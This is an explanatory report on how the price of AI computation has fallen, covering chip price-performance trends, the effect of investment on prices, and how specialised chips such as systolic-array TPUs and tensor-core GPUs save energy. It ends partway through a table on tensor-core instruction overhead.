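# The falling cost of computation for AI: production volume, specialised chips and the effect of investment

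## What a unit of computation costs, and why forecasters care

Training and running a neural network consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. The standard unit for counting them is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one multiplication or addition in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Chip makers often write this as "FLOPS", which is easy to mistake for an amount of computation.

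Forecasters care about the price of computation because the amount used tracks what AI systems can do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses computation, adjusted for better algorithms, as its central input on the grounds that few other factors predict progress as well. A developer's budget and the price per operation determine how much computation it can buy in a given year. That price has fallen for decades, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the recent gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. It is much less clear whether the price would fall at the same pace if people spent far more or far less on chips.

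### The chips and their speeds

An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles all kinds of instructions, many of them one after another. A neural network needs the same few operations on very large tables of numbers, and most of these operations can happen at once. An accelerator is a chip designed for this kind of parallel arithmetic, and the most common type is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which also relies on multiplying tables of numbers. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs now used for AI.

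*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on computation in AI forecasting, places chips on a spectrum from flexible to efficient. CPUs are the most flexible, followed by GPUs and then application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one kind of task and little else. Bitcoin mining is the extreme case, because miners repeat a single fixed function that designers can wire into the silicon, and nobody can compete without such chips. AI has no single function of that sort, so its chips have to stay more general. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an accelerator for neural networks, is more specialised than a GPU, and the industry usually counts it as an ASIC.

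A chip's speed depends on the number format, the count of bits that represent each number. Fewer bits give less exact results, but halving them roughly doubles the operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. NVIDIA lists the H100, a GPU from 2022, at 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and at 1,979 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's dedicated matrix units. The larger figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the 16-bit peak is half as high, according to a footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). Researchers normally use this lower peak, about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

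Two people can quote speeds for the same chip that differ by a factor of 15 or 30 and both be right, because the speed depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* charts the 32-bit speed and warns that modern training mostly runs in faster formats. One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the bits in each number, which gives bit-operations per second. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and both come to roughly 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second.

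### A worked example

The H100 is a good yardstick because its price and speed are well known and analysts still express the capacity of newer chips in "H100-equivalents". However, it is no longer widely bought. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the closely related H200 together made up about 1% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

Suppose a company buys one H100 for $30,000, the typical price in 2023. Dividing peak speed by price gives the chip's price-performance, about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. To get from there to operations per dollar takes two more numbers. One is the chip's working life, here four years. The other is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves, here 40%. Then:

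- Speed in use: 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- Four years in seconds: ≈ 1.26 × 10^8
- Lifetime output: ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP
- Output per dollar: 5.0 × 10^22 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP

This counts only the chip, not the server, network or electricity. *GATE* provides a cross-check, using the same price and a rounded peak of 10^15 FLOP/s to get about 10^18 FLOP per dollar for each year at full speed. Four years at 40% of that speed give 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

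The price used for this chip is fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimates $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and using the lower figure would raise the result to 1.9 × 10^18. Four years is a reasonable life for a chip in demanding use. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, though chips are still used for other work afterwards. *GATE* assumes that the stock of hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, which amounts to about 3.3 years of full output.

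The utilisation assumption is the weakest part of the H100 example. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 over its training runs, or 56% of peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. In the H100 example, 56% utilisation would give 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and 21% would give 0.9 × 10^18. The example's 40% is a guess near the middle of this range, and it also assumes that the owner never leaves the chip idle.

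Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP. At 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that much computation uses up about $60 million worth of H100s. But the developer must own or rent enough chips to finish on time, and a 100-day run would need about 29,000 of them, at a purchase price of about $880 million. Published "training costs" can mean either this full price or the $60 million, which is the share of it that covers 100 days of the chips' four-year life.

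### Buying and renting

Many users of AI chips rent them by the hour from cloud companies, and rental prices can move independently of purchase prices. A purchase price of $30,000, spread evenly over four years, comes to about 86 cents an hour. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40% utilisation, a dollar of rental therefore bought about 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP in October and 6.1 × 10^17 in March, well below the 1.7 × 10^18 an owner gets per dollar.

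Most of that gap exists because rent also covers the server, the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit. Rent for an old chip, whose purchase price had drifted down for two years, rose 38% in five months because demand had jumped. Rental prices are the better gauge of scarcity because they reflect what an hour of use is worth now, whereas a buyer pays once for years of future work. They are harder to measure, though, because quotes differ between venues. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of cloud and marketplace quotes, combined with surveys of contract prices.

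The purchase price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, whereas Google gets its TPUs for closer to what they cost to make. A fall in the price of computation can therefore come from better chips or from lower profit margins.

### The identity in the forecasts

Most forecasts of available computation rest on one line of arithmetic:

computation = spending × FLOP per dollar

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar equals the amount of computation bought by definition, provided that FLOP per dollar is based on the price buyers really pay. Forecasters add an assumption when they project spending and price separately and then multiply them. This assumes that FLOP per dollar in 2030 will be the same whether the world has spent heavily on chips by then or hardly at all.

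Epoch AI's projection of model counts treats price-performance as independent of investment. It multiplies investment in the largest computing cluster by price-performance and by the length of the training run. Investment in 2030 is $30 billion if AI disappoints, $200 billion on trend and $1 trillion in a boom, but price-performance improves by about 1.3 times a year in every scenario, with some random uncertainty around that rate. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations and notes that high investment might bring more effort to improve hardware. Earlier forecasts also treat price and spending as separate factors. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, set a price trend beside a separate ceiling on spending, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, as *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises it, multiplies price, spending and algorithmic progress.

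Forecasters can do without the identity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) multiplies growth in the efficiency of chips (1.35 times a year) by growth in their production (1.65 times a year), with limits set by the supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Money is then a result of the calculation, and the hard part becomes predicting how fast the factories can expand.

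### How much price responds to spending

Let S be total spending on computation and P the price per FLOP, and suppose that P is proportional to S^η at any given date. The exponent η (eta) is the spending elasticity of price: when total spending rises by 1%, the price changes by about η%. The amount of computation bought is S/P, so it is proportional to S^(1−η).

| η | Meaning | Computation from 10× the spending | Computation from 100× the spending |
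|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | scarcity: more spending raises the price | 6.3× | 40× |
| 0 | price independent of spending | 10× | 100× |
| −0.2 | economies of scale: more spending lowers the price | 15.8× | 251× |

At η = 1, extra spending would raise prices and yield no extra computation. The values of ±0.2 are only illustrations, but even values this small matter over the ranges that forecasters consider. Epoch AI's lowest and highest scenarios differ 33-fold. If total spending differs by the same factor, the gap in computation is about 17-fold with η at +0.2 and about 67-fold with η at −0.2.

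S must be total spending by all buyers, because a single laboratory that orders a hundred chips pays the going rate and doesn't change it. *GATE* likewise treats cost as roughly proportional to quantity for small purchases, but as rising faster than quantity when the whole world buys more at once.

We can't read η directly off the historical record, because spending rose while technology improved. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while bit-operations per second per dollar rose 2.5-fold. If η was zero, technology improved 2.5-fold regardless of spending. If η was about −0.33, the extra spending accounts for the whole improvement. If η was +0.2, the underlying gain was more than fourfold, but scarcity raised prices and partly offset it. The two totals are equally consistent with all three values, so choosing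 between them requires evidence about how spending affects price.

### Three things that "investment" can mean

"Investment in computation" covers different uses of money, which may not all push the price in the same direction.

One use is to order more of today's chips. Factories cannot add much output within a few months, so a rush of orders mostly leads to queues and higher prices, which makes η positive. Prices can also rise outside AI, because the companies that make memory for accelerators also supply phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips raised prices in all of these industries in 2025.

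Money can also go into more factories. This relieves the shortage, and larger volumes may lower the cost of each chip, but building takes time: *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production for a chip plant. Its formula for adjustment costs makes haste expensive. If x is the yearly expansion as a fraction of existing capacity, the average cost of new capacity, relative to a world without bottlenecks, is

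((ax + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

where a and χ (the Greek letter chi) set how severe the bottlenecks are, and the model's builders favour values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, purely for illustration, doubling capacity in one year costs 2.3 times the frictionless price. Spreading the same doubling over four years costs only about 1.2 times. On this account the penalty attaches to the speed of growth, and a world that reached the same level of spending slowly would mostly escape it.

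The remaining use is research into future chips, which should lower the price of computation and so contribute negatively to η. *GATE* assumes that the growth rate of hardware efficiency rises with research spending raised to a power λ, and that further gains become harder as efficiency improves. The effect is delayed because new designs must first reach production, and it applies only to chips that people have yet to buy. Chip companies pay for much of their research out of sales, so a boom in orders could plausibly raise the price of computation this year and lower it five years later. A value of η is therefore of little use without the number of years it applies to.

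## The measured trend in performance per dollar

Published estimates of the annual improvement in price-performance range from about 15% to nearly 80%. Part of the spread reflects faster progress in some decades than in others. The rest comes from differences in which chips the studies count, which prices they use and which number format they measure performance in.

Researchers also report the trend in different units. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, so 41% a year means a doubling about every two years. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 times as long as a doubling. Figures for falling prices are easy to misread because the percentage gain in price-performance is larger than the percentage fall in price. If the price of a unit of speed falls by 30% a year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much after one year, a gain of 43%.

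### Measurements up to 2022

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares four long-run datasets and concludes that computing power per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years over the preceding quarter-century, or about 78% a year. Since the 1940s, floating-point speed per dollar had grown more slowly, rising tenfold every 7.7 years, or about 35% a year. The pace varied a lot within that period. The economist William Nordhaus, who compiled one of the four datasets, put growth at under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001.

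By 2017 progress seemed much slower. AI Impacts collected launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds from Wikipedia, mostly for Nvidia and AMD graphics cards. Between about 2011 and 2017, the performance per dollar of the best-value hardware improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. Lists of the best-value GPUs from Passmark, a website that publishes benchmark results, showed a similar trend, with measured performance per dollar near the top of the lists doubling every 3.7 years. AI Impacts' researchers found many errors in their data only because a result looked unbelievable, so they expected the remaining errors to lean towards believable results.

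In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. They again used peak 32-bit speed, and found that price-performance across the whole list doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in a given month.

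The faster rate for machine-learning GPUs may not be real, since the sample has only 26 chips and the interval for the doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would make this series rise faster than the hardware improved. Their best single estimate was a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Their series for top GPUs is the closest match to what AI Impacts had measured, and its doubling time of 2.95 years is close to the fast end of the AI Impacts range of 3.0 to 4.8 years.

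### Nvidia's data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025

The older lists include many graphics cards for desktop computers, and they end before the H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only data-centre GPUs, the class of chip that AI developers mostly buy. It fits an exponential trend to each characteristic of 102 Nvidia models released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while the release price doubled every 5.03 years.

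At these rates, speed doubled about 0.70 times a year (1 ÷ 1.43) and price about 0.20 times a year (1 ÷ 5.03), so speed per dollar should have doubled about 0.50 times a year, or once every 2.0 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted speed per dollar directly and found that it grew 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.03 years. The two results need not match exactly, because the team found release prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.

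Performance per dollar improved a little more slowly for the fastest chips. For the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and price grew 22.7%, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 37% a year. Buyers pay a premium for the fastest chip, and that premium has grown.

The 16-bit trend also contains a one-off jump. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for earlier models. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Together, the 16-bit hardware and tensor cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. At 32 bits, speed per dollar rose by a slower 31.3% a year. Counting sparsity, a mode that skips some multiplications by zero, raises the 16-bit rate to 49.7%. The close match with Epoch AI's current figure of 49% is a coincidence, because Epoch AI does not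 count sparsity.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a price trend in *To Store or To Regenerate?* to work out when generating an AI image again becomes cheaper than storing it. Using data-centre GPUs from Epoch AI's hardware database, they found that the price per unit of 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year. This is a 43% annual gain in speed per dollar, close to the result for Nvidia alone. When they measured each chip's speed at the narrowest number format its matrix units support, the price fell by 41% a year, a gain of 69%. Both fits use the same chips and prices, so the number format accounts for the whole difference.

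### What the average dollar bought, 2023 to 2025

In all of these fits, a chip that sold in the millions has the same influence as one that hardly anybody bought. Epoch AI avoids this in its 2026 series by weighting 24 chips by their sales. For each quarter it calculates:

performance per dollar = Σᵢ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i that sellers shipped in the quarter. TPP stands for total processing performance, the US export rules' term for bit-operations per second. The numerator is the total speed that buyers acquired in the quarter, and the denominator is the total they spent on it. A chip that accounts for half of the spending therefore has half of the weight in the average.

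By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and estimated growth of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

Price-performance grew very unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. The shift was mostly over, and average price-performance improved by only about 2% that quarter.

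This uneven path also inflates the fitted rate. The 2.5-fold rise over eleven quarters works out at 40% a year. The regression gives 49% because it fits a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) to a curve that is flat at first and then steep, and the line starts well below the first data point. Extending the late-2025 level at 49% a year therefore assumes faster progress than buyers saw over those three years.

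Spending on these chips grew fastest before their price-performance improved. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending rose sevenfold while price-performance hardly changed. Over the next six quarters, spending rose by a factor of 2.2 and price-performance by a factor of 2.4, as a new generation of chips arrived. This doesn't prove that spending has no effect on price-performance. The money may fund research that improves chips years later, and the 2023 shortage of H100s may have kept their price up.

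Changes in what people buy can also move the average without any change in technology. In early 2023, 31% of spending went to a mixed group of chips that includes Google's older TPUs and gave about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. By the end of the year, the group's share had dropped to 13% as spending on H100s surged, so part of the flat stretch reflects a shift towards a more expensive seller.

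An export rule had a similar effect in 2025. Nvidia made the H20, a much slower relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on sales to China, and it gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025 and almost none by the third, after the US government blocked it. Overall average performance per dollar rose by 42% between those two quarters, but by only 30% if the H20 is excluded from both. Excluding the H20 barely changes the three-year trend, however, because the chip also held the average down in 2024.

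### Two chips nine years apart

Epoch AI's comparison of two chips gives a rough check on these trends. The GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as the P100, Nvidia's data-centre flagship of 2016. It does roughly 200 times the work, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

The specifications support the factor of 200. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 15,000 trillion operations per second for the GB300 at 4 bits, or 60,000 trillion bit-operations per second. The P100 performs about 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 304 trillion bit-operations, which gives a ratio of 197. A 37-fold gain over nine years is 49% a year, the same rate as the sales-weighted series. But the match depends heavily on the number format and on the choice of the P100 as the starting point, so it doesn't show that 49% is a stable long-run trend.

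Measuring performance in bit-operations excludes any speedup that comes only from using a narrower number format. The GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, but the narrower numbers explain only a factor of four. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from extra 4-bit hardware and counts in full towards the 200. According to SemiAnalysis, the GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the GB200 and improves on it only in 4-bit speed and memory.

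Counting the GB300 at 16 bits lowers the gain per dollar from 37-fold to 24-fold, or 42% a year. NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity for a rack of 72 GB300s, which is 5,000 trillion each. Without sparsity, each runs at half that speed, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which is 132 times the speed of the P100.

The same adjustment matters for the sales-weighted series, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Using its 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the fitted trend from 49% to about 40% a year, very close to the 40.8% for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007.

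The value of the extra 4-bit speed depends on whether developers use it. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025), the Institute for Progress judged that leading laboratories still worked more often at 8 bits, and it knew of none that trained large models at 4 bits in a way that exploited the new hardware. It calculated that at 8 bits the older H200 delivers 70% of the speed per dollar of the B300, the stand-alone version of the GB300. Buyers who stayed at 8 bits therefore got about 1.4 times the speed per dollar from the new generation. The Institute found the two chips about equally good value for work that depends mainly on how fast data moves in and out of memory, as running a finished model usually does.

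The starting point makes an even larger difference. The P100, the last flagship without tensor cores, cost $300 per trillion 16-bit FLOP/s at its launch price of $5,700. A year later the V100, the first chip with them, cost $92 per trillion by Zheng and colleagues' figures. A GB300 at about $43,000 costs $17. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose 37% a year over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, but 23% a year over the eight years from the V100. A large part of the improvement since the P100 happened in one step in 2017, so a forecaster who extends the trend from the P100 is in effect assuming further steps of that size.

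### Why the estimates disagree

Two other recent figures are lower than 40%. In an earlier series from Epoch AI, leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers complete systems instead of single chips, reports that the 16-bit speed of the leading installations grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. This implies that performance per dollar rose 32% a year.

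| Source | Hardware and period | Speed counted | Gain per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Computers of all kinds, about 1990–2015 | Various benchmarks | 78% | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Computers of all kinds, since the 1940s | Floating-point | 35% | 2.3 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 |
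| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 57 top GPUs by value | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | Peak speed | 30% | 2.6 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | Leading complete systems | 16-bit | 32% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
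| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | Narrowest format | 69% | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 |

For an unchanged number format, recent estimates mostly put growth in performance per dollar between 30% and 43% a year. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 3.7, and growth of 49% a year multiplies it by 7.3. Epoch AI reported two doubling times in November 2026. Its overview of AI chips gives 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, while its dashboard gives 1.7 years, based on what buyers got for their money in three recent years.

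Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit result is 11 percentage points above Epoch AI's earlier 30%. They attribute the difference to Epoch AI's method, which covered about 170 devices of many kinds, some little used, and treated the speed of matrix units as a separate trend from that of ordinary units. The result of Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They started from Epoch AI's database, kept only the data-centre GPUs, counted matrix speed and got 43%. Martin Baily and co-authors, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues also review, included laptop and desktop GPUs and left out matrix units. They found that the price of a given speed falls by about 24% a year, which is a 32% annual gain in performance per dollar.

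An unweighted fit includes a new chip from its release date, whereas a sales-weighted average moves only when buyers switch to it. The weighted average is a better measure of how much computation a given budget bought, but a worse measure of technical progress, because it also responds to export bans and to the mix of sellers. It gives more weight to Nvidia's chips, which are counted at their sale prices, than to Google's and Amazon's, which are counted at roughly what those companies pay to have them made.

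Comparisons that use each chip's narrowest number format produce the fastest trends, and Nvidia's advertised thousandfold gain in eight years is of this kind. In Epoch AI's overview, the H100 provides 17 times the computation per dollar of the P100. The prices in that overview give a ratio of about 9 with both chips at 16 bits, and 17 with the H100 at 8 bits. Developers who could move their work to 8 bits did get the larger gain, but it can't be repeated many more times because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

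Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI's estimate falls from 49% to 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted prices, so their 41% would be a few points higher in constant dollars. Inflation-adjusted estimates also depend on the price index used. Epoch AI now uses consumer prices, but its earlier series used an index of producer prices in the data industry.

**List or transaction price.** Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data shows how widely price sources can differ. Nvidia listed a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at $199,000 when the chip came out in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip. Press reports from 2023 put a single A100 at around $10,000. Part of the gap is the cost of the server's other components, and part comes from discounts and the time between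 the two prices. Epoch AI's earlier series divided the server price by eight, while its current one uses estimates of what buyers paid for the chip or module alone.

The best evidence for the H100's price is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold four million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the average was closer to $30,000. It estimates that the GB300's price is between $38,000 and $49,000.

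A pricing method that is wrong by the same factor for every chip changes the level of price-performance but not the trend. An error at only one end of the series does change the trend, and the effect is larger when the series is short. If the price at one end is 20% off, the annual rate shifts by one to two percentage points over eighteen years, and by roughly ten points over the eleven quarters of the sales-weighted series when measured from end to end.

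## How specialised chips get more arithmetic from the same silicon

In an ordinary processor, arithmetic takes up a tiny part of the energy and the chip's area. AI chips are faster mainly because their designers have removed most of the other work. This kind of saving can be made only once, so anyone extending the past trend in price-performance needs to know how much of the trend came from it.

### Where the energy goes

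A CPU runs a program as a long list of small instructions. To add two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction from memory, decode it, collect the numbers, add them and store the result. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published estimates of the energy such steps use on chips made with a 45-nanometre process. Lecture slides from IIT Guwahati reproduce his breakdown for one addition on a CPU, which takes 70 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Reading the instruction from a nearby memory uses 25 pJ, reading the numbers uses 6 pJ, and control circuits use most of the rest. A circuit that only adds needs less than 1 pJ.

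Fast CPUs waste even more energy because they predict which instructions will come next and run them out of order. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that one instruction on the ARM A-15, a phone processor, takes about 250 picojoules (pJ), while a 16-bit addition takes 0.032 pJ, about 1/7,800 as much.

Dally also combined Horowitz's energy figures with estimates of the chip area that each circuit needs:

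| Operation (45-nanometre process) | Energy (pJ) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
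| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 | – |

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes much less energy and chip area. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy and area it needs grow roughly with the square of the numbers' length. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes about 15 times as much energy and 12 times as much area as an 8-bit one, while a 32-bit addition takes only three or four times as much of each as an 8-bit addition.

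Moving data takes more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Reading one 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes about 170 times the energy of multiplying it. Distance also affects energy use within the chip. Dally gives the energy of a read as 5 pJ from a small memory next to the arithmetic units and 50 pJ from a large memory spread across the chip. Nearly all of the extra 45 pJ is used to send the address out and bring the data back.

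Horowitz's figures are old, but memory access still uses far more energy than arithmetic on newer processes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation and about 5 pJ per bit for off-chip memory access. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once, compared with about 430 times on Horowitz's figures.

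### A matrix multiplication on a systolic array

Chips can get round this problem when running neural networks, because a matrix multiplication uses every number many times. A chip can read a number once and use it in many multiplications, so it needs fewer reads for each one. A systolic array does this with a grid of multipliers that pass data directly to their neighbours.

In the type of array Google chose for its first TPU, each cell of the grid stores one weight, a number the network learned in training. In every clock cycle, a cell receives an input from the left and a running total from above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the total, and passes the total down and the input to the right.

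Take a 2×2 example, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], XW = [19 22; 43 50]

The top row of the grid holds the weights 5 and 6, and the bottom row holds 7 and 8. The first column of X (1, then 3) enters the top row from the left. The second column (2, then 4) enters the bottom row one cycle later, so that each input meets the right running total. Finished results are in bold:

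| Cycle | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | – |
| 3 | – | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The grid has done eight multiplications after reading eight numbers (four weights and four inputs). Fetching both numbers separately for each multiplication would have taken 16 reads, plus more memory accesses to store and reload the running totals.

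The energy saving grows with the size of the grid. In a 256×256 array, each input is used in 256 multiplications as it crosses. By Horowitz's figures, reading an 8-bit number from a large on-chip memory takes about 12.5 pJ, while multiplying it and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes about 0.3 pJ. Spread over 256 uses, the read takes about 0.05 pJ per multiplication. The cells also need no instructions of their own, because a single instruction can start a matrix multiplication that runs for thousands of cycles.

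An array works best on large jobs. In the example, each cell is idle half the time because data takes time to reach the far corner and then leave the grid. With 1,000 rows of inputs instead of two, the same grid would finish in 1,002 cycles and its cells would hardly ever be idle.

### The first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip that Google developed in response. Google aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. Its engineers took 15 months to design, build and deploy the chip, finishing in 2015. The chip only ran models that were already trained, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

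Google's first Tensor Processing Unit has a systolic array of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers, arranged in a 256×256 grid and running at 700 million cycles a second. Its peak speed is 92 trillion operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for data buffers. The designers left out the caches, branch prediction and out-of-order execution that take up much of a CPU.

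Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres. They used six Google applications, which represented 95% of the company's work in running neural networks. The two ends of each range below are the unweighted geometric mean of the six results and an average weighted by how much Google used each application.

| TPU compared with | Speed per chip | Performance per watt, whole server | Performance per watt, without the host CPU |
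|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 14.5–29.2× | 17–34× | 41–83× |
| K80 GPU | 13.2–15.3× | 14–16× | 25–29× |

The TPU and the K80 were both made on 28-nanometre processes, so better transistors can't explain the difference between them. Part of the difference comes from the number format. The TPU worked with 8-bit integers and the GPU with floating-point numbers, and in Horowitz's table a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes about 18 times the energy of an 8-bit integer one. Google's limits on response time also reduced the GPU's throughput, to 37% of what it could otherwise reach in one application that required answers within 7 milliseconds. The comparison doesn't show whether Google met its goal on cost, because the company kept its chip prices secret and used performance per watt as a stand-in.

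The TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second on the six applications, 23% of its peak, because its multipliers were often idle while data loaded. To keep the array busy, an application had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds for every byte of weights read from off-chip memory. One of the most heavily used applications did only 200, which limited it to about 15% of peak, or 13.6 trillion operations per second. Its measured speed was 12.3 trillion.

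Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 would have roughly tripled its speed. A larger array would not have helped. One application used 600×600 matrices, which a 256×256 array covers in nine steps taking 18 microseconds. A 512×512 array needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long and much of the array is unused, so the total rises to 32 microseconds.

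### Tensor cores

GPUs have simpler control circuits than CPUs, but until 2017 they had the same basic problem. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and collecting the numbers it works on uses about 30 pJ on a 45-nanometre process. This energy hardly depends on how much arithmetic the instruction does, so Nvidia's designers made each instruction do more.

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
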